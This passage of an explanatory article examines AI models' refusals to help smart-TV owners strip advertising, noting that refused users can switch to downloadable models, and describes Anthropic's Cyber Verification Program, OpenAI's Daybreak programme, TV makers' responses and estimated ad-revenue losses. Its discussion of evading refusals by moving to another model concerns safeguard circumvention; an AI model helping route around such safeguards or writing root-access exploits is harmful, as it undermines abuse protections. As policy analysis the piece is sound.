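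Neither side can say how many attackers gave up after a refusal and how many went to another model. The expense and effort of switching probably stop a larger share of owners than of serious attackers. Someone who expects to make money from a break-in will pay $46 and spend a weekend setting up a model, while an owner who wants to remove a banner may just put up with it. Careless or unskilled attackers may give up too, and there could be many of them.

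A filter does the most good when it blocks something that attackers cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic used the same reasoning for its rule on "high-uplift" flaws. It is a fairly good reason to filter requests for working exploits, which closed models still seem to write better than models anyone can download. The case for refusing to explain a decompiled television app is weak, because an attacker can already get that explanation from a downloadable model.

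### Verified access for a television owner

An owner who wants to keep using Claude could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic designed it for people who do security work. Applicants must provide photo ID and describe that work, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

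log4j might qualify as an independent researcher. The programme covers independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker about a flaw before publishing it, so a plan to report findings to Samsung would presumably help. Someone who only wants to know why the television shows certain advertisements has no security work to describe. They could call a test of the ACR switch security research, and Anthropic might accept that, but its list of permitted work does not mention privacy investigations.

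Approval would still not cover writing an exploit to gain root access. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, which would not reassure Brown. Some people who object to their television's data collection will not want to give an AI company images of their passport and face, and a record of their sessions.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme fits owners better because it accepts work on their own systems, but requiring a physical security key is a lot to ask of someone investigating one television. An owner who only wants to switch off apps through the developer setting probably needs neither programme, since nobody has documented a block on that work.

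### The makers' response

The published coverage includes no response to the clean-ups from any television maker, including Xiaomi, which made the set that Gathin cleaned, and Sony, TCL, Hisense and Philips, whose sets CleanYourTV also supports. It also includes no report of a firmware update that removed the developer setting or brought the advertisements back, which Rijo had warned an update might do.

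LG's long statement in September responded to what Gamers Nexus and Level1Techs, another technology channel, had found about tracking. It appeared five weeks before Gathin's post. In *LG Denies Its TVs Are Spying on You (Unless You Opted In)*, McKay (2026) quotes LG as saying that its sets "do not continuously record or transmit users' conversations". LG said they record voices only after a wake word or a button press. McKay thought "continuously" was a bit of a weasel word. Samsung appears not to have answered log4j and has no known statement on the clean-ups either.

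Faisal nevertheless wrote in late November that hardware makers were starting to push back and that "the next round of locks is already being built". The article names no television maker that was doing so. Its main support for the claim is that Luke Dicken, who used to work for a games company, forecast stricter copy protection. The only device maker whose reaction Faisal describes is M-Vave, which released open firmware for a cheap synthesizer popular with hobbyists and accommodated the people modifying it. That was probably an easy decision for M-Vave because it earns its money when it sells the instrument, whereas a television maker that did the same might give up years of advertising income.

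The clean-ups can hardly have cost the makers much so far. If each of the 150,000 people who downloaded CleanYourTV in its first two weeks cleaned one set, and each set had been earning about $24 of gross profit a year, as Roku's platform does per household, the makers would together lose $3.6 million a year. Roku's platform alone made more than $2.1 billion in gross profit in 2025. The real loss is probably smaller, because many of those people may never have run the program and the streaming apps on a cleaned set still show advertisements. Makers could block the clean-ups by removing the developer setting, but that would inconvenience the programmers who use it to test their apps, and a maker may not think recovering the lost advertising revenue is worth that.
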